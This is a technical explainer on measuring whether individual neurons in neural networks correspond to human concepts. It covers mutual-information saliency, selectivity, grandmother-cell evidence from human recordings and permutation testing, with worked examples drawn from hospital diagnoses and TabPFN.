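Bau and colleagues found that individual units match human concepts better than random directions in the same layer do. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Rotation reduces the alignment between units and concepts without losing any information, because the next layer can undo it and the network can still produce exactly the same outputs.

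This is strong evidence that the units of that layer are special, though it comes from one layer of one network. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than would be expected of an arbitrary set of axes. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument that applying the activation function to each neuron separately encourages concepts to line up with neurons.

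Some training methods can weaken the alignment. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, improved AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### Mutual information

IoU needs a cut-off that turns each activation into a yes or a no, so it treats all activations above the cut-off alike, and all those below it alike. Mutual information can use the full range of activations. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

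Uncertainty here means entropy. For a yes-or-no concept that a share p of the samples have, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A concept that half the samples have has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that all or none of them have has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a neuron and a concept is the concept's entropy minus the average entropy that remains once the neuron's activation is known.

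Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have concept A, say heart failure. A neuron fires for 30 of those 40 and for 10 of the other 60:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has concept A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not have it | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Without knowing whether the neuron fires, the entropy of concept A is 0.971 bits. Among the 40 patients for whom the neuron fires, 75% have the concept, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. Among the other 60, about 17% have it, so the entropy is 0.650 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.715 bits, so the mutual information is 0.971 − 0.715 = 0.256 bits.

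The saliency scores in ConceptTracer are normalised mutual information. ConceptTracer divides the mutual information by an entropy, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. Either entropy gives the same score in this example, because the neuron fires for 40 patients and 40 have the concept. Both entropies are therefore 0.971 bits, and the saliency is 0.256/0.971 = 0.264.

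Now take two more concepts, each of which also applies to 40 of the 100 patients:

| Concept | Neuron fires, with concept | Neuron fires, without concept | Mutual information (bits) | Saliency | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.60 |
| B | 24 of 40 | 16 of 60 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.43 |
| C | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The neuron fires for 40% of patients with concept C and 40% of those without it, so it carries no information about C and the saliency is 0. The IoU is still 0.25, because both the neuron's firing and the concept are common enough to coincide often. This is less of a problem in Network Dissection, because each unit marks few pixels.

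Treating the neuron's firing as a diagnosis of A gives the right answer for 80 of the 100 patients, even though the saliency is only 0.264. Mutual information falls faster than correlation as an association weakens. The ordinary correlation coefficient is 0.58 for A and 0.33 for B, so B's correlation is more than half of A's, but its saliency is less than a third of A's.

Mutual information also ignores the direction of the association. Suppose another neuron fires for exactly the patients for whom the first is silent. It fires for only 10 of the 40 patients with A, and its IoU is 0.11, yet its saliency is also 0.264 because its silence is as informative as the first neuron's firing. A high saliency therefore shows that a neuron's activations depend on the concept, but not that the neuron becomes active when the concept is present. Mutual information can even detect dependence when the correlation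 is zero, as with a neuron whose activation is always 1 with the concept and is 0 or 2, equally often, without it.

A related measure, pointwise mutual information, considers only the cases where the neuron fires and the concept is present. For A, 75% of firings have the concept, compared with 40% of all patients, so the measure is log₂(0.75/0.40) = 0.91 bits. Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) use a weighted variant in *CAN*, a tool for comparing image classifiers. This variant needs no human labels because CLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how well each concept word fits each image. They count a neuron as detecting a concept if the score exceeds 0.16, a cut-off from an earlier user study. Above it, more than 75% of a neuron's ten most activating images fitted the concept on average.

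### Normalisers and continuous activations

The choice of normaliser matters when one variable is much rarer than the other. By default, *normalized_mutual_info_score* in the Python library scikit-learn divides mutual information by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. It can also divide by their geometric mean, the smaller entropy or the larger one.

Suppose that only 4 of the 100 patients have a rare diagnosis, and the neuron fires for all four and for 36 others. The mutual information is 0.055 bits, and the entropy is 0.242 bits for the diagnosis and 0.971 bits for the neuron. Dividing the mutual information by the smaller entropy gives a score of 0.23. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two entropies gives 0.11, by the arithmetic mean 0.09, and by the larger entropy 0.06. These scores differ by a factor of four on the same data, so saliencies are comparable only if they use the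 same normaliser.

Mutual information is harder to estimate for real activations, which usually take many values rather than just "fires" or "silent". If every patient produces a slightly different activation, such as 0.731 or 0.734, the exact value identifies the patient and therefore the patient's label. A naive calculation would then give every neuron the maximum mutual information with every concept, even one whose labels came from coin flips. The estimate therefore has to treat nearby activations as similar.

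One approach is to sort the activations into bins and calculate as above, with one column per bin. With too few bins, the estimate misses detail. With too many, it finds associations that don't exist. For a neuron and a yes-or-no concept that are unrelated, the estimate from k bins and n samples is on average about

(k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits

With 10 bins and 100 patients, this bias is 0.065 bits, almost as much as the 0.081 bits for concept B. With 10,000 patients it is only 0.00065 bits. Normalising does not remove the bias, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, its score is not adjusted for chance. Shuffling the labels shows how large a score chance alone can produce.

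Another approach uses neighbours instead of bins. For each patient, it finds the distance to, say, the third-nearest activation among patients with the same label, then counts how many patients with either label lie within that distance. If the neuron separates the concept well, the count will be close to three, because nearly all the neighbours share the label. If it doesn't, the count for a patient with concept A will be about 3/0.4 = 7.5, since only 40% of patients have A. The estimator converts these counts into bits. It avoids arbitrary bin edges, but the analyst still has to choose the number of neighbours.

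Continuous activations also limit the choice of normaliser. Dividing by the entropy of the labels gives a more stable scale than dividing by the entropy of the binned neuron, which depends on the number of bins.

### Ranking neurons by surprisal

An earlier paper from the same group defined saliency differently. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, published in January, calculated the mutual information between every neuron and a concept but then kept only the neuron's rank. If r of the N neurons have at least as much mutual information with the concept as the neuron in question, its score is

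surprisal = −log(r/N)

They applied this to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. It has 12 layers with 192 neurons each, so N is 2,304. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Rank for the concept | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.05 |
| 23 | 4.61 |
| 1,152 | 0.69 |
| 2,304 | 0 |

Ranking gives the scores for rare and common concepts the same range, without the need to choose a normaliser. The ranks also don't change if the estimator inflates the mutual information of all neurons by the same amount. With ranks, Knauer and Rodner could write down the distribution of the scores under the assumption that no neuron favours any concept, so they didn't need to shuffle labels.

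But the rank doesn't measure how strong the association is. Every concept has a top-ranked neuron, which gets a surprisal of 7.74 unless there is a tie. If the best neuron for heart failure has a normalised mutual information of 0.6 and the best neuron for transport accidents has 0.01, both get this maximum surprisal, as does the best neuron for a concept with random labels. Rank can also understate a strong association. If 500 neurons track a common diagnosis almost perfectly, the weakest of them gets a surprisal of only 1.53, even though its association is far stronger than that of the top neuron for transport accidents.

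The score also depends on which neurons the comparison includes. A neuron that ranks first in its layer scores 5.26 if the comparison includes only that layer. If it includes all 12 layers, the same neuron can score anywhere from 0.09 to 7.74, depending on how many of the 2,112 neurons in the other layers rank above it.

Ranking also makes statistical significance harder to reach. In the test that Knauer and Rodner use, the p-value for surprisal is r/N, so it can't be lower than 1/N. To account for testing N neurons against C concepts with two measures, they multiply the p-value by 2NC. Even the top-ranked neuron then has a corrected value of 2C, which is greater than 1, so surprisal alone can never be significant. They acknowledge that ranking reduces statistical power and that the significance of their results effectively depends on neuron selectivity.

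ConceptTracer's normalised mutual information restores information about the strength of the association between neuron and concept, so it is clearly the better measure for a tool meant to show how strongly a neuron responds.

### Which measures pass basic checks?

A measure can also favour the wrong concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires only for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They score four possible descriptions of the neuron:

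| Description | Share of firings that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures on which the neuron fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of firings that fit can't distinguish "pet" from the overly general "animal". The share of fitting pictures on which the neuron fires can't distinguish "pet" from the overly specific "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct description. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision. Someone who treats the neuron as a classifier for the concept would use the names the other way round.)

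The researchers turned this idea into two tests. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels from the concept that best describes a neuron, which makes the concept too specific. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too general. In both cases, a sensible measure should give the altered concept a lower score. They tried 18 measures on neurons and linear probes in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

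Five of the 18 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't first subtract the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for all possible cut-offs. The table shows how often the scores of these and some other measures fell in the experiments on real models:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
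|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | Inconclusive |
| AUC, with the neuron as classifier | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Difference of average activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Share of firings that fit | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
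| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Most failures occur because the concept is rare. If a neuron fires on exactly the inputs that contain its concept, and these are 1 in 10,000, deleting half of the concept's labels lowers accuracy by only 0.00005, because the neuron and the labels still agree on almost every input. The IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is. The result for weighted pointwise mutual information depends on how strongly it is set to penalise common concepts. With a weak penalty, it behaves much like the share of the neuron's firings that fit the concept.

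These results affect some of the methods above. Network Dissection's IoU passes, but its human check fails because the raters saw only the regions where a unit was most active. They could not have noticed that a unit labelled "animal" ignored most animals. The user study behind the cut-off in CAN has the same weakness. Gurnee and colleagues also ranked neurons by a measure that fails, the difference of their average activations, but they used it only to select candidates for a probe, which they then evaluated with F1.

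How researchers sample the inputs also matters. To save effort, they often calculate the correlation on a mix of highly activating and random inputs. With 25 of each, correlation failed the extra labels test, and its score fell for only 60% of neurons.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a measure is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second comparison on neurons whose function was known, mostly in final layers, where each neuron stands for one class. They applied each measure to every pair of neuron and concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 both 0.81. Weighted pointwise mutual information, whose test result was uncertain, scored 0.80, only slightly below IoU. The researchers suspect that measures with a cut-off lose useful information, and that no single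 cut-off suits all neurons. They caution that neurons in hidden layers may differ from those in the final layer.

The 18 measures did not include ordinary mutual information, but one can calculate its score for a simulated neuron that matches its concept perfectly. If the neuron is active on 1% of inputs, the normalised score starts at 1. With the arithmetic mean of the entropies as the normaliser, the score falls to 0.56 when half the labels are missing and to 0.55 when there are twice as many labels. With scikit-learn's other normalisers, it falls to 0.78 or less. Normalised mutual information should therefore pass in this ideal case, though real neurons are noisier and the estimation problems described above could interfere.

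Surprisal would fail both tests. With half the labels removed, the perfectly matching neuron will normally still have more mutual information with the concept than any other neuron, so it still ranks first and its score does not change.

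## Does the neuron respond to that concept and not to others?

A neuron with a high saliency for heart failure may respond just as strongly to kidney disease or old age. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether any neuron in the brain responds to only one thing. The extreme case is the hypothetical grandmother cell, which fires only when a person recognises their grandmother, and does so every time, from any angle and in any clothes. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin proposed similar versions of the idea at almost the same time in the 1960s.

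### Recordings from human brains

The best-known evidence comes from epilepsy patients. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients. Doctors had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made neurons fire, and later showed three to eight different views of the person or thing in each of those pictures.

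The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either one neuron or several that the analysis could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. In 51 units the response generalised across different pictures of the same subject. One fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no visual features in common. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House.

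Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells, for three reasons. First, eight of the 51 units responded to two different subjects, though six of those eight were groups of neurons, so the two responses may have come from different cells. Second, half an hour of pictures covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Third, if each neuron responded to just one of, say, 10,000 familiar things, 88 pictures would include the right one for fewer than 1% of neurons. But in a larger set of such recordings, about 8 of the 42 units in an average session responded to something.

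That larger set comes from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, by Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, which used it to estimate how many things a neuron responds to. The best estimate was 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is about 50 to 150 per neuron. Each thing would activate about 5 million of the region's billion or so neurons.

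A neuron like that can easily look like a grandmother cell. If it responds to a random 0.54% of things, it has a 62% chance of responding to none of 88 pictures, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So almost four in five of the neurons that respond to any of the pictures will seem to respond to only one thing, even though each responds to dozens of others that nobody showed the patient.

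The estimate assumes that every recorded neuron helps to represent such things, and it ignores the many neurons near an electrode that stay silent. The pictures are also not a random sample. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers choose them to suit each patient, because these neurons respond preferentially to images that matter personally. This choice and the silent neurons both make the estimate too high, so some neurons may be more selective than it suggests. Still, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If the set had included no picture of Kudrow, the neuron would have seemed to respond only to Aniston.

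Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes several definitions of a grandmother cell. Under one, the cell responds only to a single percept or concept. Under another, from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, it codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. A neuron that responds to a second thing fails the first definition but may still meet the second, since a neuron that codes for one person might respond weakly to her sister without helping to identify the sister. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that highly selective neurons are also compatible with distributed representations, and that Bowers takes too narrow a view of what these can look like. The recordings rule out a code in which each neuron responds to a large share of all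 things, at least in this part of the brain, but an experiment with 90 pictures can't show that any neuron responds to only one.

### Selectivity as a share of saliency

In an artificial network, one can record every neuron and present millions of inputs. The list of labelled concepts, however, is still finite. ConceptTracer's measure of selectivity depends directly on that list. For neuron i and concept j, it is

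selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / [saliency(i, 1) + saliency(i, 2) + … + saliency(i, C)]

where C is the number of concepts in the set. In the example of 100 patients above, the neuron's saliency was 0.264 for concept A (heart failure), 0.083 for B and 0 for C. Its selectivity for A is therefore 0.264/0.347 = 0.76. Now change the set:

| Concepts in the set | Total saliency | Selectivity for A |
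|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.347 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 0.264 | 1 |
| A, B, C and D, where D has the same labels as A | 0.611 | 0.43 |

The neuron fires for the same patients in all three rows. A selectivity of 1 means only that the neuron has no measured association with any *other concept in the set*. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge this, and that smaller sets tend to produce higher selectivity.

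For a single neuron, selectivity ranks concepts in the same order as saliency, because all the neuron's saliencies are divided by the same denominator. Selectivity is useful for comparing neurons, but the choice of concepts can change which neuron is more selective. Suppose a second neuron has saliencies of 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. Its selectivity for A is 0.71, slightly lower than the first neuron's 0.76. If someone then adds labels for old age, and the first neuron has a saliency of 0.2 for old age while the second has none, the first neuron's selectivity for A falls to 0.48. The second neuron's stays at 0.71, so it is now the more selective of the two.

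### Many small associations add up

Concepts unrelated to the neuron also lower its selectivity, because estimated mutual information is never negative and so chance associations can't cancel out. For a binary neuron and an unrelated binary concept, the bias formula given earlier yields an average of 1/(2 × 100 × ln 2) ≈ 0.007 bits with 100 patients. If 40% of patients have the concept, this is a saliency of about 0.0074.

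One such concept makes almost no difference, but 350 of them add 2.6 to a denominator of 0.347, which lowers the selectivity for A from 0.76 to 0.09. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, the 350 concepts would add only 0.026, and the selectivity would be 0.71. A low selectivity may therefore reflect a small sample and a long list of concepts rather than a neuron with many functions. Subtracting the average score from shuffled labels before adding up the saliencies would remove most of this effect.

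A similar dilution seems to occur in ConceptTracer's results for TabPFN. One neuron's saliency was 0.12 higher for "other disorders of fluid, electrolyte, and acid-base balance" than for "volume depletion", but its selectivity was only 0.03 higher. Both selectivities have the same denominator, so the neuron's total saliency must be about 0.12/0.03 = 4 (between 3.3 and 5, allowing for rounding). If the concept set consisted of the 282 diagnosis codes at that level of detail, the average saliency was about 0.014, and a concept would need a saliency of about 0.4 to reach a selectivity of 0.1. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the total is due to chance and how much to weak but real associations, which one would expect among diagnoses that often occur together.

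### Broad, narrow and nested concepts

Knauer and colleagues used 24 broad diagnosis codes, 282 narrower ones and 354 even narrower ones. A neuron with the same saliency for all C concepts in a set has a selectivity of 1/C for each, which is 0.042 at the broadest level and 0.0028 at the narrowest. A selectivity of 0.05 is therefore only 1.2 times an equal share at the broadest level, but about 18 times at the narrowest.

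The neuron-concept pairs that passed the significance test formed two clusters, with higher selectivities for the broad codes and lower selectivities for the other two levels. Knauer and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, which makes sense if they calculated selectivity separately for each level. The clusters are therefore not evidence that TabPFN's neurons specialise in broad concepts. Dividing each selectivity by 1/C would make the levels easier to compare, though the result would still depend on which concepts are in each set.

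Knauer and Rodner's earlier measure, which uses surprisal instead of saliency, has the same problem more severely. If a neuron has no association with a concept, its surprisal for that concept averages 1, however many samples there are. In a set of 24 concepts, a neuron that ranks first for one, with a surprisal of 7.74, and is unrelated to the other 23 would have a selectivity of about 7.74/30.74 = 0.25. In a set of 354 concepts, its selectivity would be about 0.02. The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

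Putting concepts from several levels into one set creates another difficulty, because a broad concept contains the narrow ones. Suppose that 46 of the 100 patients have a circulatory disease, including the 40 with heart failure. The neuron fires for 1 of the other 6, the same rate as among all patients without heart failure (10 of 60). It therefore responds to heart failure and not to circulatory disease in general. But its saliency for circulatory disease is 0.204, because most of these patients have heart failure. Adding the broad concept to A, B and C lowers the selectivity for heart failure from 0.76 to 0.48.

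Separate sets for each level avoid this overlap, but they don't help with codes at the same level that tend to occur together, such as heart failure and hypertension. They also make it impossible to test whether a neuron responds to the narrow concept or the broad one.

### Measures that disagree about the same neuron

Even with a fixed set of concepts, "selective" can mean quite different things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units. They ran the ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. One of them, unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, is most active for monarch butterflies:

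| Measure | Unit 1199 | What a high score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the top 60 | 0.98 | Nearly all of the 60 most activating images belong to one class |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | 0.92 | The class's average activation is far above that of all other images |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 | Some cut-off has most of the class above it and most other images below it |
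| Recall at perfect precision | at most 0.05 | Much of the class activates the unit more than any other image does |
| Localist selectivity | no | Every image in the class activates the unit more than any other image does |

The first measure, precision, covers only the 60 images that activate a unit most. For unit 1199, 59 of those images show monarch butterflies, which makes it a butterfly detector by the cut-off of 0.75 used in earlier research. However, those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

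CCMAS is the class's average activation minus the average for all other images, divided by the sum of the two. A value of 0.92 means that the first average is 24 times the second. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds because the unit's activation is zero for over 80% of images, which keeps the second average low. CCMAS also averages all the other classes together. A unit that responded equally to 10 of 1,000 equally common classes and to no others would have a CCMAS of 0.98 for each of the ten, but its neuron selectivity for each would be about 0.08.

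Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of other images that fall below the cut-off. It gives the two shares equal weight however rare the class is. Monarchs make up fewer than 1 in 500 of the images, so even a small share of the others outnumbers them. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above unit 1199's best cut-off showed something else. (Their other figures imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%, but the point stands.)

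The last two measures in the table are the strictest. No unit met the localist standard, and the best recall at perfect precision in the whole network was 0.08. These measures may be too strict, since one mislabelled photograph can ruin the score and a larger collection of images makes a high score harder to reach. But Bowers and co-workers had found units in small recurrent networks that separated one letter or word perfectly from all others. Such units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers's explanation is that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network has to hold several items at once. Gale and colleagues note that the small size of those networks might be the reason instead.

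Different measures can also point to different concepts for the same unit. People saw dogs in artificial images designed to activate one convolutional unit. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Gale and colleagues also tested the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three networks, and none reached a precision of 0.75. Part of the disagreement between the two measures may come from the labels, because Network Dissection counts any labelled bus pixels, whereas ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, even if a bus is visible in the background.

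Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that this depends on how strictly "object detector" is defined, and suggest that a detector should at least have a cut-off at which it produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. By that standard, their case is convincing for AlexNet. A high score at the extreme of a unit's range shows what activates the unit most strongly, which is useful, but it does not justify reading the unit's ordinary activity as "butterfly".

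Quian Quiroga and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each unit in their human recordings separated its subject from the other pictures, and the median for the 51 units was 0.94. Unit 1199, treated as a yes-or-no detector at its best cut-off, has an AUC of (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. In a test with 90 pictures, it might look much like an Aniston neuron. Its many false alarms showed up only because it could be tested on hundreds of thousands of other images, which nobody can do with a patient.

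Neuron selectivity would have missed some of these failures. In the set with only A and C, the example neuron has a perfect selectivity of 1 for heart failure, although 10 of its 40 firings are for patients who don't have it. Firings on patients without any labelled concept lower the saliency and the precision but don't change the selectivity. However, precision can't distinguish a neuron with one rival concept from a neuron with scattered mistakes, which neuron selectivity does well. Both measures are therefore needed to support a claim that a neuron responds to one concept and not to others.

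There are also measures that need no concept labels. Lifetime sparseness, which neuroscientists use, takes a neuron's responses r₁ to rₙ to n inputs and calculates

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

As *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* explains, lifetime sparseness (S) is near 0 if the neuron responds equally to everything and near 1 if it responds to only a few inputs. The example neuron, which fires equally for 40 of 100 patients, has an S of 0.61 whichever concepts are labelled. Because S doesn't depend on the labels, it can be high even if the few inputs the neuron responds to have nothing in common.

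### Separating unique from shared information

Neuron selectivity handles nested and duplicate concepts badly because it counts the same information more than once. Knauer and colleagues suggest partial information decomposition as a remedy for future work. For two concepts, this method divides what they jointly reveal about a neuron into four parts: information that only the first provides (U₁), information that only the second provides (U₂), information that either provides alone (redundancy, R), and information that only the combination provides (synergy, Y). The parts must satisfy three equations:

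- information from the first concept = U₁ + R
- information from the second concept = U₂ + R
- information from both together = U₁ + U₂ + R + Y

The first concept here is heart failure and the second is circulatory disease. On its own, heart failure provides 0.256 bits about whether the neuron fires, and circulatory disease provides 0.201. If we already know whether a patient has heart failure, circulatory disease adds no information, because the neuron fires for 1 in 6 patients without heart failure, whether or not they have circulatory disease. The two concepts together therefore also provide 0.256 bits. If no part can be negative, the only solution is U₁ = 0.055, U₂ = 0, R = 0.201 and Y = 0.

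This correctly identifies heart failure as the concept the neuron follows, which the two saliencies, 0.264 and 0.204, could not establish. For A and its duplicate D, all 0.256 bits are redundant and neither concept has unique information, which is also correct because their labels are identical.

Synergy appears when we measure the information neurons provide about a concept, rather than the information concepts provide about a neuron. In the table of four photographs, each neuron has a saliency of 0 for "shows a person", but the two neurons together provide 1 bit of information about it, all of which is synergy.

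The method has two serious drawbacks. First, three equations don't usually determine four unknowns, so one has to choose a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that can give different answers. Second, the number of parts grows from 4 with two concepts to 18 with three and 166 with four, so a full decomposition over 354 diagnoses is infeasible. It is more realistic to compare a neuron's top concept with one rival at a time, such as the broader code that contains it or a diagnosis that often accompanies it.

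## Could the score come from chance or from the probe itself?

An analyst who searches enough neurons and concepts will find some high scores by chance. In the example of 100 patients, the neuron fired for 24 of the 40 patients with concept B, which gave a saliency of 0.083. If its firing were unrelated to B, the probability of a score at least that high would be about 0.0016. That would be good evidence of a link for a single neuron chosen in advance. But Knauer and colleagues searched a version of TabPFN with 24 layers of 192 neurons, or 4,608 in total. If each of these fired for 40 patients at random, about seven would reach 0.083 for concept B.

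They also used 660 concepts, which makes about 3 million neuron-concept pairs. If every concept were as common as B, almost 5,000 pairs would reach 0.083 by chance, and the highest score among them would probably be about 0.2. Concept A's saliency of 0.264 would still stand out, but not by much.

A trained probe can also score well for the wrong reason, because training can make it memorise the right answers in its own weights.

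### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what luck can do by breaking the link between activations and labels on purpose. ConceptTracer's version combines it with a max-statistic correction, which works like this:

1. Shuffle the order of the samples once and hand out the labels in the new order, so that each patient gets another patient's complete row of labels.
2. Recompute the saliency and neuron selectivity of every pair.
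3. Keep only the highest saliency and the highest neuron selectivity.
4. Repeat many times.
5. For each real score, find the share of shuffles in which the maximum was at least as high. This share is the p-value.

A pair with a p-value below 0.05 therefore scores higher than every pair in more than 95% of the shuffles. If no neuron is related to any concept, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search is at most 5%.

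The four invented photographs show how much difference the maximum makes. Neuron 1 matches "striped" perfectly, so their saliency is 1. Here is one possible shuffle:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Labels now come from | Striped? | Zebra? | Shows a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sofa | 0 | 0 | Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rider on a brown horse | 0 | 2 | Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
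| Man in a striped shirt | 2 | 0 | Zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra on its own | 2 | 2 | Rider | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Striped" now applies exactly where neuron 2 is silent, so that pair has a saliency of 1. For neuron 1 and "striped" alone, 8 of the 24 possible orders give a saliency of 1, so the p-value is 0.33. But in all 24 orders, at least one of the six pairs has a saliency of 1, so the corrected p-value is 1. Four photographs are far too few to rule out chance.

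The table also shows why the test uses the same shuffle for every concept. After the shuffle, any photograph labelled "zebra" is still labelled "striped", and any hospital record labelled "heart failure" is still labelled "circulatory disease". If each concept were shuffled separately, a neuron could match heart failure by luck without matching circulatory disease, and the test would compare the real neuron selectivities with ones that the real labels could hardly produce.

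The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would be impractical here. With B shuffles, and the original order counted as one more, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). After multiplying by 3 million, reaching 0.05 would take about 61 million shuffles. The max-statistic correction doesn't multiply the p-values, so a few thousand shuffles are plenty. Knauer and colleagues don't report how many they used.

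The maximum sets a single threshold for every pair in the search. Chance produces much higher neuron selectivities in a set of 24 broad concepts than in a set of 354 narrow ones, so if an analyst pools the two sets, the broad concepts set the threshold for the narrow ones too. Using a separate maximum for each set avoids this, but the analyst must then also correct for the number of sets.

Even so, this is a clear improvement on the January test, which required Knauer and Rodner to assume that scores were independent across neurons and across concepts. They listed this as a limitation, since neurons in a layer and codes in a hierarchy are plainly related. Shuffling preserves both kinds of relationship. Estimating mutual information also biases the shuffled scores upward just as it does the real ones, so the bias alone can't make a pair significant.

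Shuffling does require the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every order of the labels is equally likely. Hospital records may not satisfy this. The original training data contain 353,150 visits to an emergency department by 182,588 patients, so many patients appear more than once. Someone with heart failure at one visit will probably have it at the next, and the network will probably produce similar activations both times. Two such visits provide less evidence than visits by two different patients, but a test that shuffles visits individually treats them as independent, which makes p-values too small. Knauer and colleagues used much smaller samples, which reduces the problem, but they don't mention removing repeat visits. Shuffling labels by patient rather than by visit would be safer.

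### Dependence is not preference

The null hypothesis is that the activations are independent of all the labels. A small p-value is evidence that some association exists, but it doesn't identify which one, because the shuffle destroys them all at once.

A highly significant score can still be misleading. The neuron described earlier that follows heart failure also has a saliency of 0.204 for circulatory disease, but only because 40 of the 46 patients with a circulatory disease have heart failure. Fewer than one shuffle in a million would give this neuron such a high score for circulatory disease.

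A restricted shuffle can separate the two concepts:

- To test circulatory disease, shuffle its labels only among patients with the same heart failure label. Among the 60 without heart failure, the neuron fires for one in six whether or not they have another circulatory disease. No shuffle can show a weaker association than that, so the p-value is 1.
- To test heart failure, shuffle its labels only among the 46 patients with circulatory disease. The neuron fires for 75% of those with heart failure and 17% of those without, and only about 1% of shuffles give a difference as informative as this.

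This comparison depends on the six patients who have one condition without the other. If two diagnoses always occurred together, there would be nothing to shuffle. With several hundred overlapping diagnoses, an analyst would also need a model of how likely each one is given the others. The conditional randomization test is a general method of this kind. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) combines it with TabPFN to test whether an input feature carries information about an outcome, given the other features. The idea isn't limited to inputs, so it might also work for neurons and diagnoses.

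Significance also depends heavily on the number of samples, as it does in TCAV's t-test. Suppose a yes-or-no neuron fires for 40% of patients, and 40% of patients have the concept. To survive a Bonferroni correction for 3 million pairs, the saliency must be about 0.07 with 352 patients, the smallest training sample in the ConceptTracer experiments, but only about 0.003 with 7,512, the largest. In the larger sample, a pair can be significant even if the association is far too weak to be of practical interest.

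### "Salient and selective" or "salient or selective"?

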